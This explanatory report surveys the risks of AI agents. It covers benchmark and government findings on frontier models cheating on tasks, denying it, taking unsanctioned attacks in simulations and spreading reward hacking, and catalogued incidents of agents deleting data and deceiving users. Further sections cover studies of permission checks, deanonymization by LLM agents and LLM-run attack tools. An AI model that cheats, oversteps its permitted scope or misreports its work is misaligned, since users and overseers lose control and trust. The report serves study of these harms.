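| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end almost reaches Neon's score. As with attack success rates, a model with a low average can still fail consistently in one scenario. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2.

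Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its results also show that a model can resist attackers well and still misbehave when nobody attacks it. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, but they cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

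*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models from leading companies on security tasks in July and caught all five cheating. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the figures as minimums.

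Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions against outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The test was a simulation, and the filters that normally block such actions were switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the best score on Gray Swan's test, is a later model than GPT-6 Astra.

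The same model can also behave very differently depending on the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Vaid told agents that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. An employer that tests an agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team of agents.

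Cheating on small tasks might also be a warning about larger ones. Cawley (2026) makes this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a score on Gray Swan's test doesn't measure how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

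Developers' own figures on overeager actions often don't measure how frequently agents take them. Anthropic, for example, collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code attempted something dangerous that went beyond its instructions, then ran its automated check on them. The check missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate measures only how well the check catches these actions.

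Anthropic later examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate across all sessions is probably much lower, because this sample included only flagged ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

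Public complaints show what goes wrong outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2%, or 622 reports, as destructive actions. It rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These figures don't measure how often such problems occur, because the reports come from sites that programmers use and people rarely post about an agent that did its job.

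Failures are hardest to notice when the agent hides them. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overreached and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, and users who read only the agent's final report might have caught none of these five. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

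### Does it help to ask a person first?

The usual remedy is to make the agent ask before each important step. This works when the user reads the request, understands it and knows something the agent doesn't. If Muse had asked Robb that night whether to give his address to a stranger, he would almost certainly have said no.

Claude Code used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a problem in itself. But users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to one substantial question than to a stream of small ones, although some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns.

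In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers caught six that it missed, so using both together would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

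Anthropic was promoting auto mode as a replacement for manual approval, and the experiment may have favoured it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The drop over the course of a session is harder to attribute to these factors, because it compares testers under the same conditions.

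The commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for software to detect. Real overeager actions can be harder to judge. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check has to infer what the user meant, which an attentive user would already know. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

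Many users had stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. About half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual subscribers in August. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

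### Limits that work when nobody is watching

Other limits don't depend on the user's attention. If an action is easy to undo, a mistake does little harm even when nobody catches it beforehand. Claude Code, for example, can edit files inside the user's project without approval or an automated check, because the project's version history lets the user review the changes later. An email agent could move messages to a bin instead of deleting them, or save replies as drafts. The dishwasher agent could choose a repair firm that allows free cancellation.

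A spending limit works differently, by capping the total loss. Suppose a shopping agent makes ten wrong purchases of $200 each in a month. If the user caught them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about $1,730 of the $2,000 would still go through, though the testers were reviewing code and the rate for shopping may be quite different. A monthly limit of $300 would keep the loss to $300 or less, however many of the wrong purchases the user missed.

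These limits have gaps too. Someone has to notice a mistake in time to undo it, and the agent that deleted another team's file didn't report what it had done. A useful undo feature therefore needs a record of actions that the agent doesn't write itself. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database or leaking a document.

Neither limit would have protected Robb, because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it. Approval requests are most useful before irreversible steps like sharing an address, provided they are rare and easy to understand. Users who are asked to approve every click soon get into the habit of saying yes, but Muse needed to ask Robb only one question before it sent a buyer to his door.

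## What happens to the personal data agents gather?

Personal data about an agent's user goes to the provider, into the agent's memory, and to the people and websites the agent deals with. The agent also collects data about other people, who may never find out. Users can control some of what happens to their own data, although deleting a conversation often leaves copies elsewhere. Other people must rely mainly on data protection law, which helps them much more against employers than against private individuals, and more in Europe than in the United States.

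### Where the user's data goes

Matt Robb, the keyboard seller whose address Muse gave to a stranger, had entered that address as a pickup point in his Facebook Marketplace profile. According to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), he also gave Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to Marketplace. Robb later learned that Muse had shared the address because of this permission. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him first.

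The provider receives far more than the agent passes on to others. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that serves one user. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that this machine holds both the agent and the user's data. Giving each user a separate machine makes it harder for one user's agent to reach another user's files, but the data is still on Meta's computers. According to Axios, users can watch Muse's browser. This lets them see which pages Muse opens, but not what Meta stores from those pages.

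Connecting an account can give an agent years of records at once. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. Disconnecting the card later doesn't take back what the agent has already read.

Search queries can also carry private details out of a connected account. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT may use information from a conversation to write a web search, though some connected sources restrict this.

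Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent reading a user's messages also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the same concern about employers, whose data a worker could expose by connecting a work account to an agent.

Users and providers can disagree about what the user has permitted. Jason Aten, the technology columnist whose private messages Muse reportedly read, wrote in Inc. Magazine that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac. A Meta spokesperson replied that Muse could do this only if a user switched on both Apple's "Full Disk Access" setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither permission. On October 2, 2026, Apple announced new Mac controls, warning that agents could reach mail,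 messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

### Retention, training and human review

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the screen immediately, but the memory summary built from it can remain for another 30 days, according to OpenAI help pages cited in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). ChatGPT's agent, which can operate a browser, also leaves screenshots and logs. Magic Mirror Security, a security vendor, says OpenAI removes these within 90 days after the user deletes the chat. A screenshot could reveal more than the chat because it captures everything on the page, such as a bank balance the user never asked about.

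Dots have a separate memory setting. A user can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what a dot has already received. Users can ask OpenAI to show, correct or delete their personal information, though their rights vary by location. Muse users can delete their message history and some other information.

Deleting data from one product may not delete it from another. OpenAI has retired its Atlas browser, and deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete Atlas data. Former users with questions or requests about that data have to use OpenAI's privacy portal or contact its support staff.

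*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training unless the user opts out. On personal ChatGPT plans, the setting that controls this is "Improve the model for everyone". Additional restrictions can keep information from some connected apps out of training, so whether a friend's email can be used may depend on the app that supplied it.

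OpenAI doesn't train on data from its Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default. An employee who uses a personal account for the same work loses that default protection, and a teacher who used one to handle pupils' records could create a more serious problem. OpenAI also says that a person's privacy controls depend on their plan, account type and workspace settings, so two colleagues using the same agent may have different options.

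Meta says the information Muse learns stays secure for each user. That is a promise to protect each user's data from outsiders and other users. Meta could keep it and still use the data for training or let its own staff read it.

Human review is separate from training. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* shows that people other than the user may read a chat. Reviewers would learn much more if they could also see the emails, documents and web pages an agent had opened. Before connecting an account, a user should check who can read what the agent retrieves and whether the provider trains on it.

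### Why public facts can do more harm together

Suppose a woman discusses her illness on a health forum under an invented name. In other posts, she mentions her job, her town and a race she ran in May. Her employer's website and the race results give her real name but not her illness. Anyone who connects these pages learns both her name and her illness.

Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's earlier finding that zip code, birth date and gender could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Another study found that four points in time and space could single out 95% of people in mobile phone data.

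Until recently, identifying someone who posted under a false name required either neatly structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Most people who posted this way were safe because nobody would take the trouble. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that language models have removed it. The models mostly use the same clues as a human investigator, but work much more cheaply.

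The US Supreme Court used the same phrase in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists wanted the FBI's compiled criminal record of one man. Many entries in such a record were already public in courthouses around the country, but the Court found a privacy interest in the compilation and let the FBI withhold it.

An agent can also produce false claims when it combines facts. It may merge the records of two people with the same name and attribute one person's debts to the other. No website published that claim, so the person it harms has no page to correct and may never learn why a landlord or an employer turned them down.

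### How well can agents identify people?

Lermen and colleagues tested whether agents could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Each user's public profile linked to a LinkedIn page, so their identities were already known. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each person and asked who it was.

The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in about a quarter, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agents identified between 25% and 52% of the users, and between 72% and 90% of the names they gave were right.

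Another experiment used transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect their privacy. A researcher named Li had already used agents to identify 6 scientists from 24 of the transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. It identified 9 people, apparently named 2 others wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the remaining 22.

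Lermen and colleagues judge that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but it also processed more transcripts, and the success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 25%. Both rates are uncertain because the researchers had to check the matches by hand. Still, these participants hadn't linked their interviews to their names, and removing some details from the transcripts didn't protect all of them.

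The researchers also built a system to match accounts in large collections without searching the live web. They set it to answer only when it was confident enough that 99% of its matches would be right. It linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. But it matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities, where the older method matched none. People who discuss only films may reveal too little for an agent to identify them reliably.

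The 67% figure probably overstates the risk to a typical anonymous user. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. The researchers expect an attacker to identify fewer of the users who are careful, but see no reason for the rate of wrong guesses to rise.

If the agent correctly identified fewer people, each name it gave would be less trustworthy, even if its rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person for about 7% of profiles. If it did the same with more careful users but correctly identified only 10% of them, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong. Someone who acted on those names could harass or reject a person who had nothing to do with the account.

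### Who has duties under data protection law?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. The UK has its own version with largely the same structure. Both assign duties according to who decides what happens to the data.

The controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When an employer uses an agent under a business contract, the employer is usually the controller and the provider is its processor. If the provider also uses the data for its own purpose, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. With a consumer product, the provider is usually a controller for much of the data because it decides how long to keep the data and what else to do with it.

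If a manager asks an agent to "find out whether this person is reliable", the agent decides what to search for and which facts to keep. But software can't be a controller. The employer chose the purpose and the tool, so it can't avoid its duties by saying that the agent selected the facts.

The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals when they use data for purely personal or household purposes, such as keeping an address book. This exemption protects the agent's user but not its provider. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. The court ruled in 2003 that it didn't cover a church volunteer in Sweden who had written about her colleagues on a public website, and in 2014 that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

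The GDPR covers personal data even when it is publicly available online. In 2008, the Court of Justice confirmed that EU data protection law applied to a Finnish business that collected and republished public tax records. A controller still needs a legal basis for collecting public data. It often relies on "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its reasons against the effect on the person. Public availability can count in the controller's favour but isn't decisive.

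Stricter rules cover data about health, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive subjects. One exception allows the use of such data if the person has "manifestly made public" the information. The woman on the health forum made her posts public, but arguably not the fact that she is the person who is ill. An agent that connects the posts to her name creates that sensitive information.

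A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally tell that person within a month what kinds of data it holds, why it wants the data and where it got them. There are exceptions, for instance when contacting people would take disproportionate effort.

People can also ask a controller to erase their data. The controller must do so if, for example, it no longer needs the data or collected them unlawfully, but it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. After erasing data, it must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In practice, the right to erasure depends heavily on the duty to inform, because people can't ask a controller to erase data they don't know it has.

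The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its first report on agents in January 2026. It describes four scenarios for how agents might develop over the next two to five years and discusses what they could mean for data protection. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy notes that the report is explicitly not guidance. But organisations can't wait for special rules, because existing duties under the UK GDPR still apply to agents (Data Protection Report, 2026). The ICO (2026) said it would monitor the technology throughout the year and work with developers and deployers so that they understand their legal duties.

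### The same search by a tenant and an employer

Suppose a tenant in the UK or the EU is about to rent a flat from a private landlord, and asks an AI agent what it can find about the landlord by name. The agent reads property records, court judgments, news stories and social media posts, then writes a two-page summary. An employer later gives the same agent a job applicant's name, and it searches the same kinds of sources.

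The tenant is probably exempt from the GDPR because choosing a home is a personal matter, but the employer isn't, because recruitment is part of its business.

| Question | Tenant researching a landlord | Employer researching an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person who ordered the search need a legal basis? | No | Yes, probably legitimate interests |
| Must they tell the person they researched? | No | Yes, normally within a month, including where the facts came from |
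| Does data protection law limit what they may collect? | No | Yes, to what is necessary for the hiring decision |
| Can the person have that copy erased? | No | Often, once the employer no longer needs it |
| What is the provider's role? | Usually controller for what it stores | Usually processor, but controller for any use of its own |

The duties differ because the purposes do, even though the facts and the software could be identical in both cases. Tenants can therefore lose the exemption if their purpose changes. The 2003 ruling suggests that the exemption no longer applies if the tenant posts the summary on a public website to warn others. The exemption also wouldn't cover a shopkeeper who ran the same search before renting business premises. Other laws, such as those on harassment and defamation, apply to the tenant whether or not the exemption does.

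The landlord may still have rights against the provider. If the agent keeps the summary in its memory, the landlord could ask the provider to erase it. But the tenant doesn't have to mention the search, so the landlord is unlikely to know there is anything to erase.

When an employer uses an agent to research a job applicant, it is safer to ask only for the qualifications and work history that matter for the job. An open request for "everything about this person" could turn up a pregnancy, a religion or a trade union membership. Once a manager has read that, the employer may struggle to prove that the information played no part in the hiring decision. The employer can explain the search in the privacy notice it gives all applicants, before the agent runs. It should also check important facts with the applicant, because the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate.

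Further rules apply if the agent rejects applicants without meaningful human involvement. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The UK relaxed this restriction in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still contest such a decision and ask for a human to intervene. According to the law firm Howes Percival, the ICO planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions later in 2026.

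### How the United States differs

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. A tenant there can usually compile public facts about a landlord without any data protection duties, because state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses.

The employer's duties depend partly on who compiles the file. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that orders a background report from a "consumer reporting agency" must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must also give them a copy. These duties generally don't apply when the employer's own staff search the web. An agent falls between these two cases because the provider's software compiles the file, but on the employer's instructions. It is unsettled whether that can make the provider a consumer reporting agency.

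State law can add other duties. California's privacy law gives job applicants at larger companies the right to know what data the company collects about them and to ask for its deletion, but the law excludes much publicly available information. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that a company's inferences about a person can count as personal information even if the company drew them from public sources. An applicant may therefore have no right to see the list of public posts an agent found, but could have a right to see the agent's conclusion that they are likely to quit within a year.

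## What changes when very many people use agents?

Some risks are minor while few people use agents but become serious when millions do. Attacks get cheaper to run, websites receive more automated visits, and agents that share a model may all do the same thing at the same moment. Security agencies have already observed cheap automated attacks on many organisations. The burden of extra traffic is only partly observed, because measurements mostly cover companies' bulk crawlers rather than agents running errands for one person. The risk of many agents overwhelming a booking system or an emergency line at once is still theoretical.

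### Attacks get cheaper

Most criminals attack a target only if they expect to gain more than the attack costs. Suppose one in a thousand attacks on small firms succeeds and brings in $5,000. The average attack is then worth $5, so nobody would pay a skilled hacker $200 to attempt one. An agent that makes the same attempt for $2 is profitable, and its owner can send it to every small firm with a website. Schools and small employers have often been safe because they weren't worth attacking, and cheap agents weaken that protection.

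Much of the activity officials described in autumn 2026 involved ready-made software in which a language model runs the break-in. The best-known program is Artex, a free tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation arranges an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. According to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals have used Artex since at least August, and it lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. Some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. The developer took the original down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

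On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the spread of AI tools, combined with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to other models. The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

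CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that attackers use the same methods with these tools but can try more organisations and more routes into each one. It recommends familiar defences: installing updates promptly, taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, using login methods that resist phishing, and giving each account only the access it needs.

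This is good news for organisations that already do these things, but many don't. The NCSC warned that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but that may change if their makers start to value stealth.

On December 5, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI lists signs that an agent is behind an attack, such as very fast decisions, modified retries within moments of a failed request, and immediate use of any password the attacker finds. Some attackers leave "artex" in their user-agent string, the label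 a program sends to a website to identify itself.

None of these agencies has published a count, so the size of the increase is unknown. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI didn't name the agencies targeted or the groups responsible. As late as November 3, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This doesn't contradict the NCSC's later statement, because attacks with agents can rise sharply and still be a modest share of all attacks.

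### What Japan's figures measure

The most striking numbers are in a summary of recent data leaks from unauthorised access by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
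| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate and five times September's. The October reports included four breaches that each affected more than 10 million people, compared with two in the previous six months. The true total is higher because the figures leave out sectors that report to other regulators, such as finance and telecoms.

However, one attack on a widely used service can produce many reports, because a contractor that handles personal data and the companies that hired it may all report the same breach. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each of them had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. Companies also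 report breaches when they discover them, so some of October's reports may concern earlier break-ins.

The regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but doesn't say what share. A security executive quoted in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) attributed many of the attacks to established Russian-speaking criminal groups. Other experts interviewed for the article said AI helps such groups get past the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies.

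More direct evidence comes from JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's responses to cyberattacks. Working with foreign security firms, it found about 1,000 servers, online since October, that it suspects of launching AI-driven attacks. Most of them hosted Artex or similar platforms and appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Agents therefore probably contributed to Japan's surge. But the servers may have targeted websites worldwide, and nobody has published a match between them and the 830 reports, so the ninefold rise does not measure how much damage AI has added.

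### Misuse beyond hacking

Other kinds of misuse get cheaper in the same way. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per search in their identification experiments. At that price, trying to identify the people behind 10,000 anonymous accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. No one has a good count of how often people use such searches to do harm.

A more speculative worry is that agents will hire people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that divides a crime into small jobs and posts them on gig-work sites such as Fiverr. Each worker might see only a harmless errand, such as collecting a parcel. Agents can already post errands on a site called RentAHuman, where one requested somebody to meet its user at a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. This is partial evidence that agents can hire people, but Krook's criminal cases are hypothetical.

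### More visits from machines

A bulk crawler copies as much of a website as it can, often to collect training data for a model, while an agent doing a task for a user opens only the pages it needs, much as the user would. The distinction is not always clear. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that an agent asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages, or give that job to a second agent.

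The best-documented costs come from bulk crawling. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request pages that almost nobody reads, which have to come from the main data centres at greater cost.

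Smaller organisations are less able to cope with extra traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. In a 2025 survey by the GLAM-E Lab, which studies digital collections, 39 of 43 libraries, museums and similar institutions said their traffic had increased, and 27 of those blamed bots gathering training data. The survey is too small to show how common the problem is.

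Publishers can also lose readers, since someone who gets an answer from an AI product may never visit the page it came from. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, calculated that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic's products sent back. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and its count misses some visits that begin in an app, but the imbalance is far too large for the missed visits to explain.

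Cloudflare has also tried to separate crawling by purpose. In the year to mid-2025, about 80% of the AI crawling it saw was for training and about 2% was in response to a user's request. Crawling in response to users' requests grew more than fifteenfold over the course of 2025. But these figures predate Muse and dots, and they cover only bots that Cloudflare can identify. An agentic browser in a logged-in session looks much like its user, and Pattison and colleagues note that newer agents can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that used to reveal bots.

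A rough calculation suggests that personal agents don't yet add much to total web traffic. If Muse opened 40 pages a day for each of its roughly 2.5 million daily users, it would make 100 million page requests a day across the whole web. Wikipedia alone serves several hundred million page views a day. Many agents visiting one small website at once could still put a heavy load on it.

Bulk crawlers also cause problems for people who use agents responsibly. According to Pattison and colleagues, early AI bots ignored robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to keep out, and website owners reacted to the extra traffic by treating all automation as malicious. The paper mainly presents the consumer's side, and a library with an overloaded server may not care whom an agent is working for. But a limit on the number of requests would protect the library without excluding an agent that opens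 three pages.

### Agents that act alike

When many people want the same thing, demand spreads out because they hear about it at different times, prefer different options, and often give up. Agents remove some of this variety. If a thousand people in one town ask agents to find a dishwasher repair firm, and most of the agents use one of a few models and read the same reviews, many of them may well choose the same firm. Model output is partly random, so the choices won't be identical, but they will probably vary less than people's would.

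Timing can be a bigger problem than choice. Suppose a clinic releases 200 appointments at nine in the morning and 10,000 people want one. If they visit the booking site over three hours, it receives about one visitor a second. If 10,000 agents are waiting for nine o'clock, it receives 10,000 requests almost at once. Agents that retry every five seconds would add 2,000 more each second. The site may crash even though the number of patients hasn't changed. Agents could also make the shortage worse by reserving several appointments each and cancelling the spares later.

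A complaints office similarly relies on complaining taking some effort, because most people with a small grievance never write in. Suppose a shop has sold 50,000 televisions, and a tenth of the buyers have an agent that requests refunds when prices drop, like the dot in OpenAI's example. A price cut could then bring 5,000 claims in one morning. At ten minutes each, that is more than 800 hours of work. Every claim might be valid, and helping people to challenge unfair charges is one of the benefits Pattison and colleagues hope for. But the office still could not answer anyone quickly, including people with urgent complaints.

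Emergency lines have the least spare capacity. Twenty operators spending three minutes on each call can take 400 calls an hour. If agents that can make phone calls acted on the same false report of a gas leak and made 1,000 calls, they would occupy every operator for two and a half hours. Stein mentions this danger, along with "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash.

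A shared model can also turn scattered mistakes into one large failure. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on any day, and their errors are independent, about 100 fail each day, and support staff can plan for that. If the agents always fail together, all 10,000 fail on about one day in 100, perhaps after a faulty update to the model, and none fail on the other days. The average is the same in both cases, so a provider that reports only an average error rate could miss the danger.

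Some strategies in the prompt injection competition worked on models from several companies, which is some laboratory evidence that different agents share weaknesses. But Stein wrote in early 2026 that structural risks, which include flooding and bank runs, were "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Stein was summarising the field, not reporting a result of the 177,000-tool study, which didn't monitor any public service. The summary also predates Muse and dots.

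### What would show that this has changed?

Concert ticket sales crashed booking sites long before AI agents existed, and an attack can look similar, so a crash alone wouldn't be enough evidence that agents were responsible. Server logs would be more convincing if they showed thousands of accounts with different owners making nearly the same requests within seconds, and a provider confirmed that its agents sent them. At a complaints office, the sign of heavy agent use would be a jump in claims without a matching rise in sales or faults, especially if many of the claims had almost the same wording. A shared failure would appear as the same error in the same hour in products from different companies that use one model.

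Always-on assistants reached North America before Europe, so a retailer that sells in both regions could check whether refund requests rose faster in North America during autumn 2026. It would have to allow for differences such as local sales and holidays. Emergency services could start by recording how many calls come from a synthetic voice and how many of those turn out to be unfounded. Without such counts, a lack of reported surges in requests or calls is only weak evidence that none have happened.

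## May an agent use a website whose owner objects?

In the United States, hacking law is unlikely to stop an agent that works through the user's own browser. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Perplexity probably hadn't broken that law when its customers used its agent to shop on Amazon against Amazon's wishes. Amazon can still block agents it can detect and enforce the terms its customers accepted. The ruling depended on how Perplexity built its agent, so it may not protect assistants such as Muse, which browse from the provider's computers.

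### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on sites where the user is logged in.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant for a phone charger. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as clicking the second result. The Assistant clicks, Comet requests the next page, and the cycle repeats. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant but never contact Amazon's servers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

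Amazon had objected to Perplexity's agents before Comet existed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that around late 2024 Perplexity agreed to stop using them on Amazon, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither worked.

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the label a browser sends to a website. Amazon wanted the label to show when the Assistant was active, but said it would use that information to block the Assistant, which gave Perplexity a reason not to provide it.

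### The rulings so far

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation. It must also show that Perplexity obtained information this way and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

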